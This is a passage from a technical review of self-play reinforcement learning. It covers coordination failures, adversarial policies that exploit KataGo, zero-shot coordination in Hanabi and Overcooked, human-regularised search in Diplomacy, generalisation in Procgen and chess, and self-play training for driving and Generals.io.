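Two small games show the difference. In both, two players choose Left or Right at the same time. In *matching pennies*, the first player wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses one if they differ. In the *coordination game*, both players get a point if the choices match and nothing if they differ.

| Choices | Matching pennies (first player, second player) | Coordination game (first player, second player) |
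|---|---|---|
| Both Left | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Both Right | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Different | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. A player who does this averages zero against any opponent, even one who always plays Left. Similar reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. At an equilibrium, the opponent can't gain by switching strategy, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, the switch can't hurt the player. All equilibria guarantee the same average result, so it doesn't matter which one a program finds.

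Self-play offers no such safety in the coordination game, where "both Left" and "both Right" are both equilibria. An agent whose training settles on Left scores a perfect 1 with its own copy, as does one whose training settles on Right, but the two score 0 with each other. If half of all runs settle on each side, the average score in cross-play is ½, no better than tossing a coin. Longer training would not help, because neither agent has anything left to learn from its copy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, conclude that where cooperation with people matters, self-play alone does not guarantee good performance, even with infinite computing power.

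The other player's mistakes also help a program in competitive games and hurt it in cooperative ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a program that assumes the other player will choose well. In a competitive game, it takes the branch that would earn it 3 points if the opponent chose well, but the opponent errs and it gets 7. In a cooperative game, it takes the branch that would earn it 8 if the partner chose well, but the partner errs and both get 1.

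Cooperative self-play also generates less variety than competitive self-play. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that a competitive learner keeps earning reward by exploiting its opponent, which keeps producing new situations. In cooperative play, once two partners have a convention that works, neither gains by trying another one alone.

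The guarantee for zero-sum games holds only for an exact equilibrium strategy. Unless that strategy is also subgame perfect, the guarantee covers only play from the starting position. Go is far too large for anyone to check whether a program has found such a strategy. A strong program may have weaknesses that its own copies never exploit, and the practical concern is how hard they are to find.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

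Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an *adversary*, a program designed only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the policy network to predict replies during its tree search. To give the adversary a chance of winning early on, they first trained it against older versions of KataGo that used little search.

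The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It exploited the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, under which a few hopeless stones left on the board deny the opponent the territory around them. KataGo passed while such stones were still there, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

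Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary found the *cyclic attack*, in which it gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo does not react to the danger in time. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% when the program used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched network, it won more than 97% of games at a superhuman level of search and 72% at 10 million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

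The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, who beat amateurs. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players.

These win rates describe the worst case, because the adversary trained specifically against KataGo. An opponent with merely an unusual style would probably not find the attack by chance. But other programs share the weakness. The adversary won games against other superhuman Go programs that it had never played, and human experts learned the technique well enough to beat several programs consistently without a computer's help.

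Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, had already misled strong Go programs by adding one or two pointless stones to positions from recorded games, usually inside territory that one side already controlled. They used a strong program running 800 simulations to check that each added stone was worth no more than a pass. In 58% of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, they found a position where two added stones made KataGo, running 50 simulations, choose a losing move. Amateur players who reviewed the examples agreed that 90% of the moves were obvious mistakes.

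Wang and colleagues call this test unrealistic because KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and the altered history implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues object that the passing trick depends on a scoring method that players rarely use. That is a fair criticism of the first adversary, but the cyclic attack does not involve passing. Lan and colleagues' result is better evidence about unfamiliar positions than about unfamiliar opponents.

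### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with rings in them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But when they trained that adversary further against the new network, its win rate rose to 92%. It needed only a slight variation of its old strategy and 8% as much computing as the defence.

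They also found the *gift attack*, which exploits an unrelated weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo's designers had built in an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but it did not prevent the mistake.

Their own defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the defender trained until it could handle the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, even with 65,536 visits per move. A new attacker from outside the arms race was trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation. It beat the defender 81% of the time at 512 visits per move, but only 4% of the time at 4,096.

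The remaining defence replaced the network itself. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution caused the weakness, because it might lead a network to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that does not rely on convolution. The program reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained version of the cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games.

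| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

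The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the figures should not be read as a description of later versions.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness and call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". The transformer result is good evidence for the first claim, since a program without convolution failed in the same way, although they allow that a much deeper transformer might not. The evidence that self-play is the cause is weaker because they reached it by elimination and may not have considered every possible cause. They also name deep learning in general as a possible cause. Every program they attacked had learned by self-play, so they had no other training method for comparison. A useful test would be to attack a network of the same design that had learned from human games or trained against a varied population of opponents. If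 such a network also misjudged rings, self-play could not be the whole explanation.

The narrow-training explanation fits part of this evidence, since adding rings to the training stopped the known attack. But the protection did not carry over to rings of a slightly different shape, which amateurs handle easily. As with Nim, the network seems to have learned many cases without learning the rule behind them. A better prior might help, but none of the three defences tried to build in the idea of a ring, and changing the network did not provide it.

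### Partners who have never met

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of each colour in order, and can spend a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. The team can score up to 25 points, but the game ends early after three mistakes. Because hints are scarce, good partners develop conventions that give a hint more meaning than its literal content.

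Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents to play the card game Hanabi with each of four methods, and paired agents from separate runs. One method, *other-play*, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. An agent can't rely on a convention such as "a hint about red means play your newest card", because its partner may see red as blue. Another method also trains agents to predict whether each card is safe to play or discard, a task designed for Hanabi.

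| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Plain self-play produced teams that played almost perfectly together but whose members could hardly play with anyone else. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The same algorithm had trained both agents, and each had excellent scores when paired with itself, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the failure.

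Other-play maximises the average score against randomly relabelled versions of the agent's own strategy:

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here J is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Hu and colleagues illustrate other-play with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 in training. But the nine are interchangeable, so a stranger who also picks one of them will match that choice only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both players can single out from the rules.

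This method uses no human data, but it relies on built-in structure, since the designers must specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. It also improved play with human partners. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent scored 15.75 on average and ran out of lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 and 85% for teams with the self-play agent.

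The self-play agent in that experiment had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so cross-play between such similar agents can greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem in Yokai, another cooperative game, by pairing other-play agents that have different networks and implementation details.

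Giving up conventions altogether makes an agent more reliable with unfamiliar partners but lowers its score with copies of itself. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested an agent without conventions in three-player Hanabi. It scored 20.52 with its own copies and 20.41 with separately trained versions, whereas other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36. With a bot that imitates people, the two methods scored only 13.10 and 12.18 respectively, so neither handled human conventions well.

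### Why the rules do not reveal human conventions

Swapping Left and Right in the coordination game doesn't change the rules, so a learner that knows only the rules has no reason to prefer either side and must be equally likely to settle on each. If everyone it later meets plays Left, it has a 50% chance of matching them. More computing power cannot improve this, because the rules don't contain any information about which side people play.

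Real conventions often have this arbitrary element. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents inventing a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. Conventions can also matter when the alternatives aren't exactly equivalent. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom even if it would have worked out a different solution itself.

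This is the clearest case so far in which a learner needs information that wider self-play cannot provide. But some conventions, like choosing the 0.9 lever, follow from the rules, and only the arbitrary ones require evidence about people. An agent can get that evidence from past experience, or it may be able to learn a partner's habits by watching if the task lasts long enough.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested how reliable such evidence is in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. In some of the five kitchens the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one neither can make soup alone.

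The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained one model on half of the data to imitate human players, and a second on the other half to stand in for people in tests. They then trained one agent by self-play, one in a population of three agents, and one with the first model as its partner, usually after some initial self-play. The agents that never trained with a human model scored far lower with the stand-in than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match a simple imitation of human play.

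The self-play agents had become too specialised. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited there while the stand-in or a real person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with partners who came the other way.

In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with a human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and the population (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games in which they judged participants were not cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The effect was also smaller with people than with the stand-in, perhaps because people can adapt to an agent's odd habits.

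The human model may have helped only because it behaved less predictably and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, because population training should also make an agent robust, yet it failed. But their population was three agents with the same network design, which is not very diverse. They also suggest training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens as a better test, and concede that self-play might then work much better.

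### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy lets researchers compare opponents and partners in nearly the same game. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. The "no-press" version forbids conversation, so players have to signal their intentions through their moves.

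Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, it scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But its play was far from an equilibrium. A program trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time, much as the adversaries beat KataGo.

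In a seven-player game, one player's gain still comes at the others' expense, but players need temporary allies to get far. The researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another. If the agents were equally good, each player would average one seventh of the total score, or 14.3%. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, and a version of the researchers' own method that started from networks trained on human games and kept the human-trained network for proposing moves.

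| One copy of | With six copies of | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started version | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started version | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started version | 2.2% |

The two DORA runs are the most informative pair. A single copy of each scored well below 14.3% among six copies of the other. If one run had simply been stronger, it should have scored above that, so the results suggest that each run had learned conventions the other did not share.

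In the later study, Bakhtin and colleagues entered DORA in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13%, close to an equal share, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Its play did not collapse against people, but was much less impressive than in the two-player game. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. The margins of error, about four percentage points, were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but DORA was clearly weaker than Diplodocus.

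### Keeping self-play close to human play

Diplodocus starts from a policy that imitates human players and pays a penalty for departing from it. If Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, and π_human is the imitation policy, the agent chooses its policy π to maximise

F(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / π_human(a))

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the human policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β, which the papers write as λ, sets the strength of the penalty.

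To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_human(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_human(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into F, the terms with π_human cancel, leaving

F(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. The solution is therefore π ∝ π_human · exp(Q/β). The agent starts from the human probabilities and raises them for actions with higher rewards.

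Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and B is worth 1 point more. With β = 10, the agent chooses B about 11% of the time. With β = 0.5 this rises to 45%, and with β = 0.1 the agent almost always chooses B. An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero however good it is, so the penalty can also limit how well the agent plays.

In the coordination game, the reward of each choice depends on the partner. Suppose people play Left 90% of the time and both learners use this objective. If each plays Left with probability p, then Left is worth p and Right is worth 1 − p, so p must satisfy

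p / (1 − p) = 9 · exp((2p − 1)/β)

With β = 0.5, the only solution is p ≈ 0.98, so both learners adopt the human convention, Left, and follow it more consistently than people do. With β = 0.1, there is a second solution at p ≈ 0.0004, where both learners almost always choose Right. A weak penalty may therefore not rule out the wrong convention, although learners that start from human play would still converge on Left.

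Jacob and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the divergence from the human policy is at most D/β, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. In Diplomacy, with a penalty of 0.1, their search predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

During search, Diplodocus repeatedly adjusts its policy using a rule that approaches the formula for π* as the search goes on. It draws β at random from several values to represent players who stick more or less closely to typical human play. For its own moves it uses a small β, so it models others as behaving in a fairly human way while playing more strongly itself. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies a similar method to Hanabi and keeps the human policy fixed so that the agent cannot drift away from human conventions.

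Human games helped much more when they continued to constrain learning than when they only supplied the initial weights. In games among a mixed pool of programs, Bakhtin and colleagues found that DORA, which learned from scratch, scored 13%, and a similar agent whose networks began from human games scored 15%. The two versions of Diplodocus, which were penalised during self-play for departing from human play, scored 28% and 29%. Without that penalty, self-play moved the human-started agent steadily away from human play.

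### Cooperation through varied kitchens

Jha and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They used ordinary self-play, with no human data and no population of partners, but changed the environment in every game. They call this method *cross-environment cooperation*.

The first test used an open grid where two agents score when they stand on different green squares. Agents that always trained on one arrangement learned fixed roles, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and failed with partners from other training runs. The cross-environment agent trained with random starting points and goals, but never on the standard arrangement. On that arrangement, with unfamiliar partners, it earned 0.931 of the maximum reward, while a perfect partner would have earned 0.955. It used the same learning algorithm and as much computing as the fixed-role agents, so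 the gain came from more varied training.

Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for Overcooked that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and excluded the five standard ones from training. The cross-environment agent did better with unfamiliar AI partners in those five kitchens than agents that had trained there. In 100 further kitchens unseen by any of the agents, two leading methods that train in a single kitchen scored zero. One of these methods trains with a diverse population of partners, so variety among partners did not make up for always using the same kitchen.

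They then tested the agents with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than the population method, although that method had trained in the test kitchen. It scored lower than E3T, the strongest single-kitchen method, but people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating to play with, and it had the fewest collisions. Training the cross-environment agent further in the test kitchen improved its results with unfamiliar AI partners there but made it worse in new kitchens.

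This strongly supports the narrow-training explanation, but the new kitchens were partly familiar. The generator reused the wall layouts of the five standard kitchens and rearranged the equipment, and its designers made sure that every kitchen was solvable. Jha and colleagues note that agents in an earlier project, which did not rule out impossible kitchens, generalised poorly to new partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) found that choosing kitchens and partners with which the agent had scored poorly worked better than choosing them at random, while a criterion taken from competitive games did worse than random choice.

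Training in varied kitchens probably helps because it encourages habits that are useful with almost anyone, such as giving way and watching where the partner is going. A cook in Overcooked can see what the other is doing and has hundreds of steps to respond. Two strangers choosing among nine identical levers cannot watch and adjust to each other in this way, and they would not learn which lever people usually pull by practising with other sets.

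## Varied training without human knowledge

Agents that practised in randomly generated kitchens learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners without any human data. If varied training can do the same elsewhere, the fourth premise in the case for priors is false, because something other than priors can supply what narrow self-play leaves out. The evidence depends heavily on how unfamiliar the test is, since a program may handle a new level of a game it knows and still fail at tasks less like its training.

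### Contexts and the generalisation gap

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) represents the problem as a family of environments indexed by a *context*. The state is s = (c, s′). The context c stays fixed for an episode (one play of the game), while s′ changes as the agent acts. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, c is the position of the blocked square and s′ is the arrangement of pieces.

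An agent trains in a limited set of contexts and then has to act in the full range. If J(π, c) is the average total reward of policy π in context c, the *generalisation gap* is

gap = (average of J(π, c) over the training contexts) − (average of J(π, c) over all contexts)

An agent that completes 90% of its training levels and 50% of levels from the full range has a gap of 40 percentage points. A small gap does not prove competence, since an agent that fails every level has no gap.

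Researchers usually draw the training and test contexts from the same generator, a program that produces levels at random. The test levels are new, but they vary in the same ways as the training levels. A harder test uses contexts that the generator could not have produced, such as a real city for a driving agent trained on invented roads.

### Counting levels in Procgen

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how the gap shrinks as training becomes more varied. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a generator varies the layout, graphics and object placement of the levels. Their agents saw only the screen, started from random weights and learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method, without self-play or human examples.

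The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap. An agent could spend 2 million steps on each level when it had 100 levels, but only 20,000 when it had 10,000, so practising on more levels improved performance on new ones far more than practising longer on each.

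In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, enlarging it also raised the agents' scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think easier levels helped the agents learn skills they needed on harder ones.

A further experiment kept the levels in a fixed order. The agent began every episode on the same level and moved to the next each time it succeeded, much as in an ordinary Atari game. Most agents became competent at the early levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Learning curves from a fixed sequence can therefore look like progress when the agent is mostly memorising.

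These results are old, and the gap depends on the learner as well as the levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better. Still, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reported that leading algorithms had significant gaps in all 16 games under the usual protocol, which allows only 200 or 500 training levels.

### Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one

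More training levels help partly because they show the agent which features of a level matter. An agent trained on too few levels faces a kind of uncertainty in the test that it never faced in training. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The robot can memorise the few training maps, so relying on the map works every time in training and gets the higher reward. In a new zoo, the map is better only if the robot can read more than 95% of unfamiliar maps correctly.

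An environment is *partially observed* if the agent cannot tell from what it sees which situation it is in. Poker is partially observed because the other players' cards are hidden. The new zoo is fully observed, since the map shows where the otters are, but a robot that cannot read the map is no better off than if the information were missing. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward in the test equals its average reward across the environments that remain possible after training, weighted by their probability. The policy that maximises this average may not be the best policy for any of those environments.

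One of their proofs uses two environments that we can adapt to show the effect of training. Suppose every level has a symbol on the wall that indicates whether it belongs to context A or B. At each step the agent can wait, go left or go right.

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average if A and B are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Right | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

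In training, the agent memorises the symbols, always picks the right direction and earns 10 points in a ten-step episode. Waiting would earn nothing, so the agent learns not to wait. On a new level with an unfamiliar symbol, the agent guesses. If it guesses at random and repeats the guess for all ten steps, it scores −5 on average, which is worse than the 0 it would score by waiting.

More generally, if the agent reads new symbols correctly with probability q, each step is worth q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2 on average. Guessing is better than waiting only when q is above ⅔. Training on more levels or building in a hint about what the symbols mean can raise q, so varied training and priors can substitute for each other here.

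An agent with a memory can do well without either. It goes left once, and if it loses 2 points, it goes right from then on. Even with q = ½, this earns 10 points half the time and −2 + 9 = 7 the other half, for an average of 8.5. But ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn this strategy, because its first choice on a training level is always correct.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same failure in an experiment. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It could keep guessing until it was right, but lost a point for every wrong answer. It trained on 10,000 pictures. When it misjudged a new one, it repeated its wrong answer until time ran out. A version that never repeated a wrong guess did better on new pictures, although both performed equally well in training.

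Ghosh and colleagues' remedy trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. On new levels, it clearly beat PPO in three of the four Procgen games they tried and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained network, but the four-policy method avoided this decline. The method uses no knowledge of the games. Ghosh and colleagues say that better built-in biases cannot fully solve the problem, because the usual training objective ignores the agent's uncertainty.

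The argument applies less directly to AlphaZero, whose search uses the exact rules of the game it is playing. Its uncertainty is about who is winning, and it can reduce that uncertainty by searching further, which an agent that acts from a screen image cannot do.

### Starting self-play in the middle of the game

A board-game program can get more variety from its own games. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, changed only where AlphaZero's training games begin. Their method, Go-Exploit, starts some games from the normal first position and the rest from a random position in an archive. Two versions archive positions from earlier self-play games, and the other two archive positions that the search examined, including many that no game reached.

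Trudeau and Bowling trained each program 30 times and played the trained programs against each other. At the end of training, the four versions of Go-Exploit scored between 59% and 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and between 64% and 67% in Go on a 9 × 9 board. They had visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game. Their value networks were also more accurate in games from the normal start, even though AlphaZero had trained only on such games. In Connect Four, the average squared error was 0.196 for AlphaZero and between 0.151 and 0.170 for Go-Exploit.

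Variety may not explain the whole improvement. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many for the same amount of training data, and each game supplies an independent result to learn from. The experiments tested strength in the same game from the usual start. They show that training from varied starts need not weaken a program's play from the usual one, but they don't measure how well it plays from positions outside its own experience.

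KataGo also varies its starts, sometimes by playing the first few moves straight from its policy network, without search, and sometimes by branching off from an earlier game with a different move. When Trudeau and Bowling added these techniques to AlphaZero in Connect Four, they helped only slightly. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* points out that Go-Exploit has a weakness too, because it picks positions from the archive uniformly instead of favouring the most useful ones.

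KataGo's developer, David Wu, also varied the game itself, training a single network on boards of many sizes, up to the full 19 × 19, and under several sets of scoring rules. That network can therefore play many forms of Go, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Yet the varied training did not teach it to judge the safety of large rings, and it still lost to the cyclic attack.

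### Chess positions designed to fool computers

*Diversifying AI* tests how far such training carries over. The researchers assembled 53 chess positions, called the Penrose set after two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose. Many are *fortresses*, in which one side has far more material but cannot break through, so the game is a draw. The program had to judge whether each position was won, drawn or lost. The researchers write that people can solve most of the puzzles in the study.

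A lightly trained version of AlphaZero judged 3.64% of the set correctly after a search of a million simulations. The researchers then started half of its training games from positions in this set and another set of hard puzzles, without revealing the solutions, and its score rose to 96.23%. The program can therefore learn to judge these positions by trial and error, but it was tested on the same positions used in training.

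To test generalisation, the researchers trained the program on 36 of the positions and held out 17. They did this in two ways:

| Positions held out | Correct on held-out positions |
|---|---|
| 17 chosen at random | 88.24% (15 of 17) |
| Penrose's original position and all its variations | 11.76% (2 of 17) |

The set contains groups of closely related positions, which the researchers made by adding, removing or moving a few pieces. With a random split, most held-out positions had close relatives in the training set, and the program did well. When the training set lacked those relatives, it failed almost completely, even though it had practised on other fortresses. It seems to have learned about particular structures without learning the general idea that a side with more pieces may be unable to make progress.

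This is some of the best evidence that varied training can fall short. But 36 positions, many of them near-copies, provide very little variety compared with Procgen, where some games needed thousands of levels. Training on thousands of generated fortresses with different structures would be a fairer test.

The light training also exaggerates AlphaZero's weakness. A fully trained version that had never practised on the puzzles scored 40.88% with a million simulations. Using 100 times as much search raised this only to 45.28%, so full ordinary training helped far more than extra search.

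The same researchers tried another source of variety that needs no puzzles. They trained a team of ten players within one network and rewarded nine of them for placing their pieces differently from their teammates. The program selected among the players' answers by comparing their search results. On a set of 200 puzzles that had troubled chess programs, the team solved 77.57%, compared with 66.03% for ordinary AlphaZero. The gain on the Penrose set was only about four percentage points. These figures come from one training run of each program, but they suggest that variety in playing style helps somewhat with unfamiliar positions.

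### Learning to drive from self-play

A driving policy can be tested in conditions much further from its training, because outside researchers have built benchmarks with their own roads and traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human drivers. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in training, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

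The simulator had only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, but it randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored them. Up to 150 road users at a time started in random places and headed for random destinations. One small network controlled all of them, from lorries to pedestrians. Each road user received its own size and reward weights, so that some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. They could not see each other's weights or destinations, so they had to cope with behaviour they could not predict. Each therefore trained with a wide range of partners, even though all were copies of the same network.

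Most driving is uneventful, so rare situations would normally have had little influence on learning, as in AlphaZero. The researchers discarded up to 80% of the training data, keeping the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Some skills still took a long time to appear. When an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one, the agents crashed early in training, and they managed the merge reliably only after about 90 million km. After a much shorter run, the researchers might have concluded that self-play could not teach this skill.

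The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best earlier result on each, including those of programs built specifically for that benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. In many of the others, the car already overlapped another road user, often a pedestrian, when the scenario began, or a simulated road user drove or walked into it.

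The three tests differ in how far they depart from training. The paper credits the synthetic training maps to the makers of CARLA, so the CARLA roads were probably the most familiar. The maps in nuPlan and Waymax come from real cities and were new to the policy, as were the errors that real sensors introduce. The benchmarks took their scenarios from recordings of human driving, but simple rules controlled the other vehicles during the tests, so the results do not show how the policy would interact with people. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios also lasted only 8 to 14 seconds.

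The policy's inputs and reward supplied some driving conventions. The policy could see where the lanes ran, and its reward penalised driving out of line with them, running red lights and ignoring stop signs. Mirroring a map of a place where people drive on the right produces one where they drive on the left, so the policy could learn to tell from the map which side to use. Self-play alone cannot reveal which side people drive on, but the map allowed the policy to handle nuPlan, which includes both kinds of traffic. Conventions that are missing from both the map and the reward are harder to learn. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

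Later researchers have also questioned how varied the training was. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and the same model of motion for every road user. *SHRED* (2026) points out that most of the variety came from the numbers that set each agent's type and style. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes another team's attempt to reproduce the approach with different software and several changes to the training. The resulting drivers did not match Gigaflow's performance, so Gigaflow's success may depend on details of its training or on its enormous scale.

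Despite these limits, the driving result is strong evidence against the fourth premise. The policy started from random weights, saw no human driving and did well on real road layouts it had not trained on. Human recordings would not necessarily have given it broader experience. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes human demonstrations as a fixed and narrow source, whereas self-play keeps producing new situations.

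### New opponents on random maps

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the squares near their own territory. Every game takes place on a new random map, so no program can succeed by memorising a fixed route.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a Generals.io agent from random weights in seven days on four graphics processors. It trained only against its current self, saw no human games and received a reward only for winning or losing. During two months on the game's public ranking, it came first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

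An earlier bot by two of the same researchers began training with recordings of expert games, received extra rewards for intermediate goals, and reached the top 25 of the ranking. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against it and lost the other because of a connection failure. The new agent had a different network and a much faster simulator, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data. It does show that top-level play in this game doesn't require such data.

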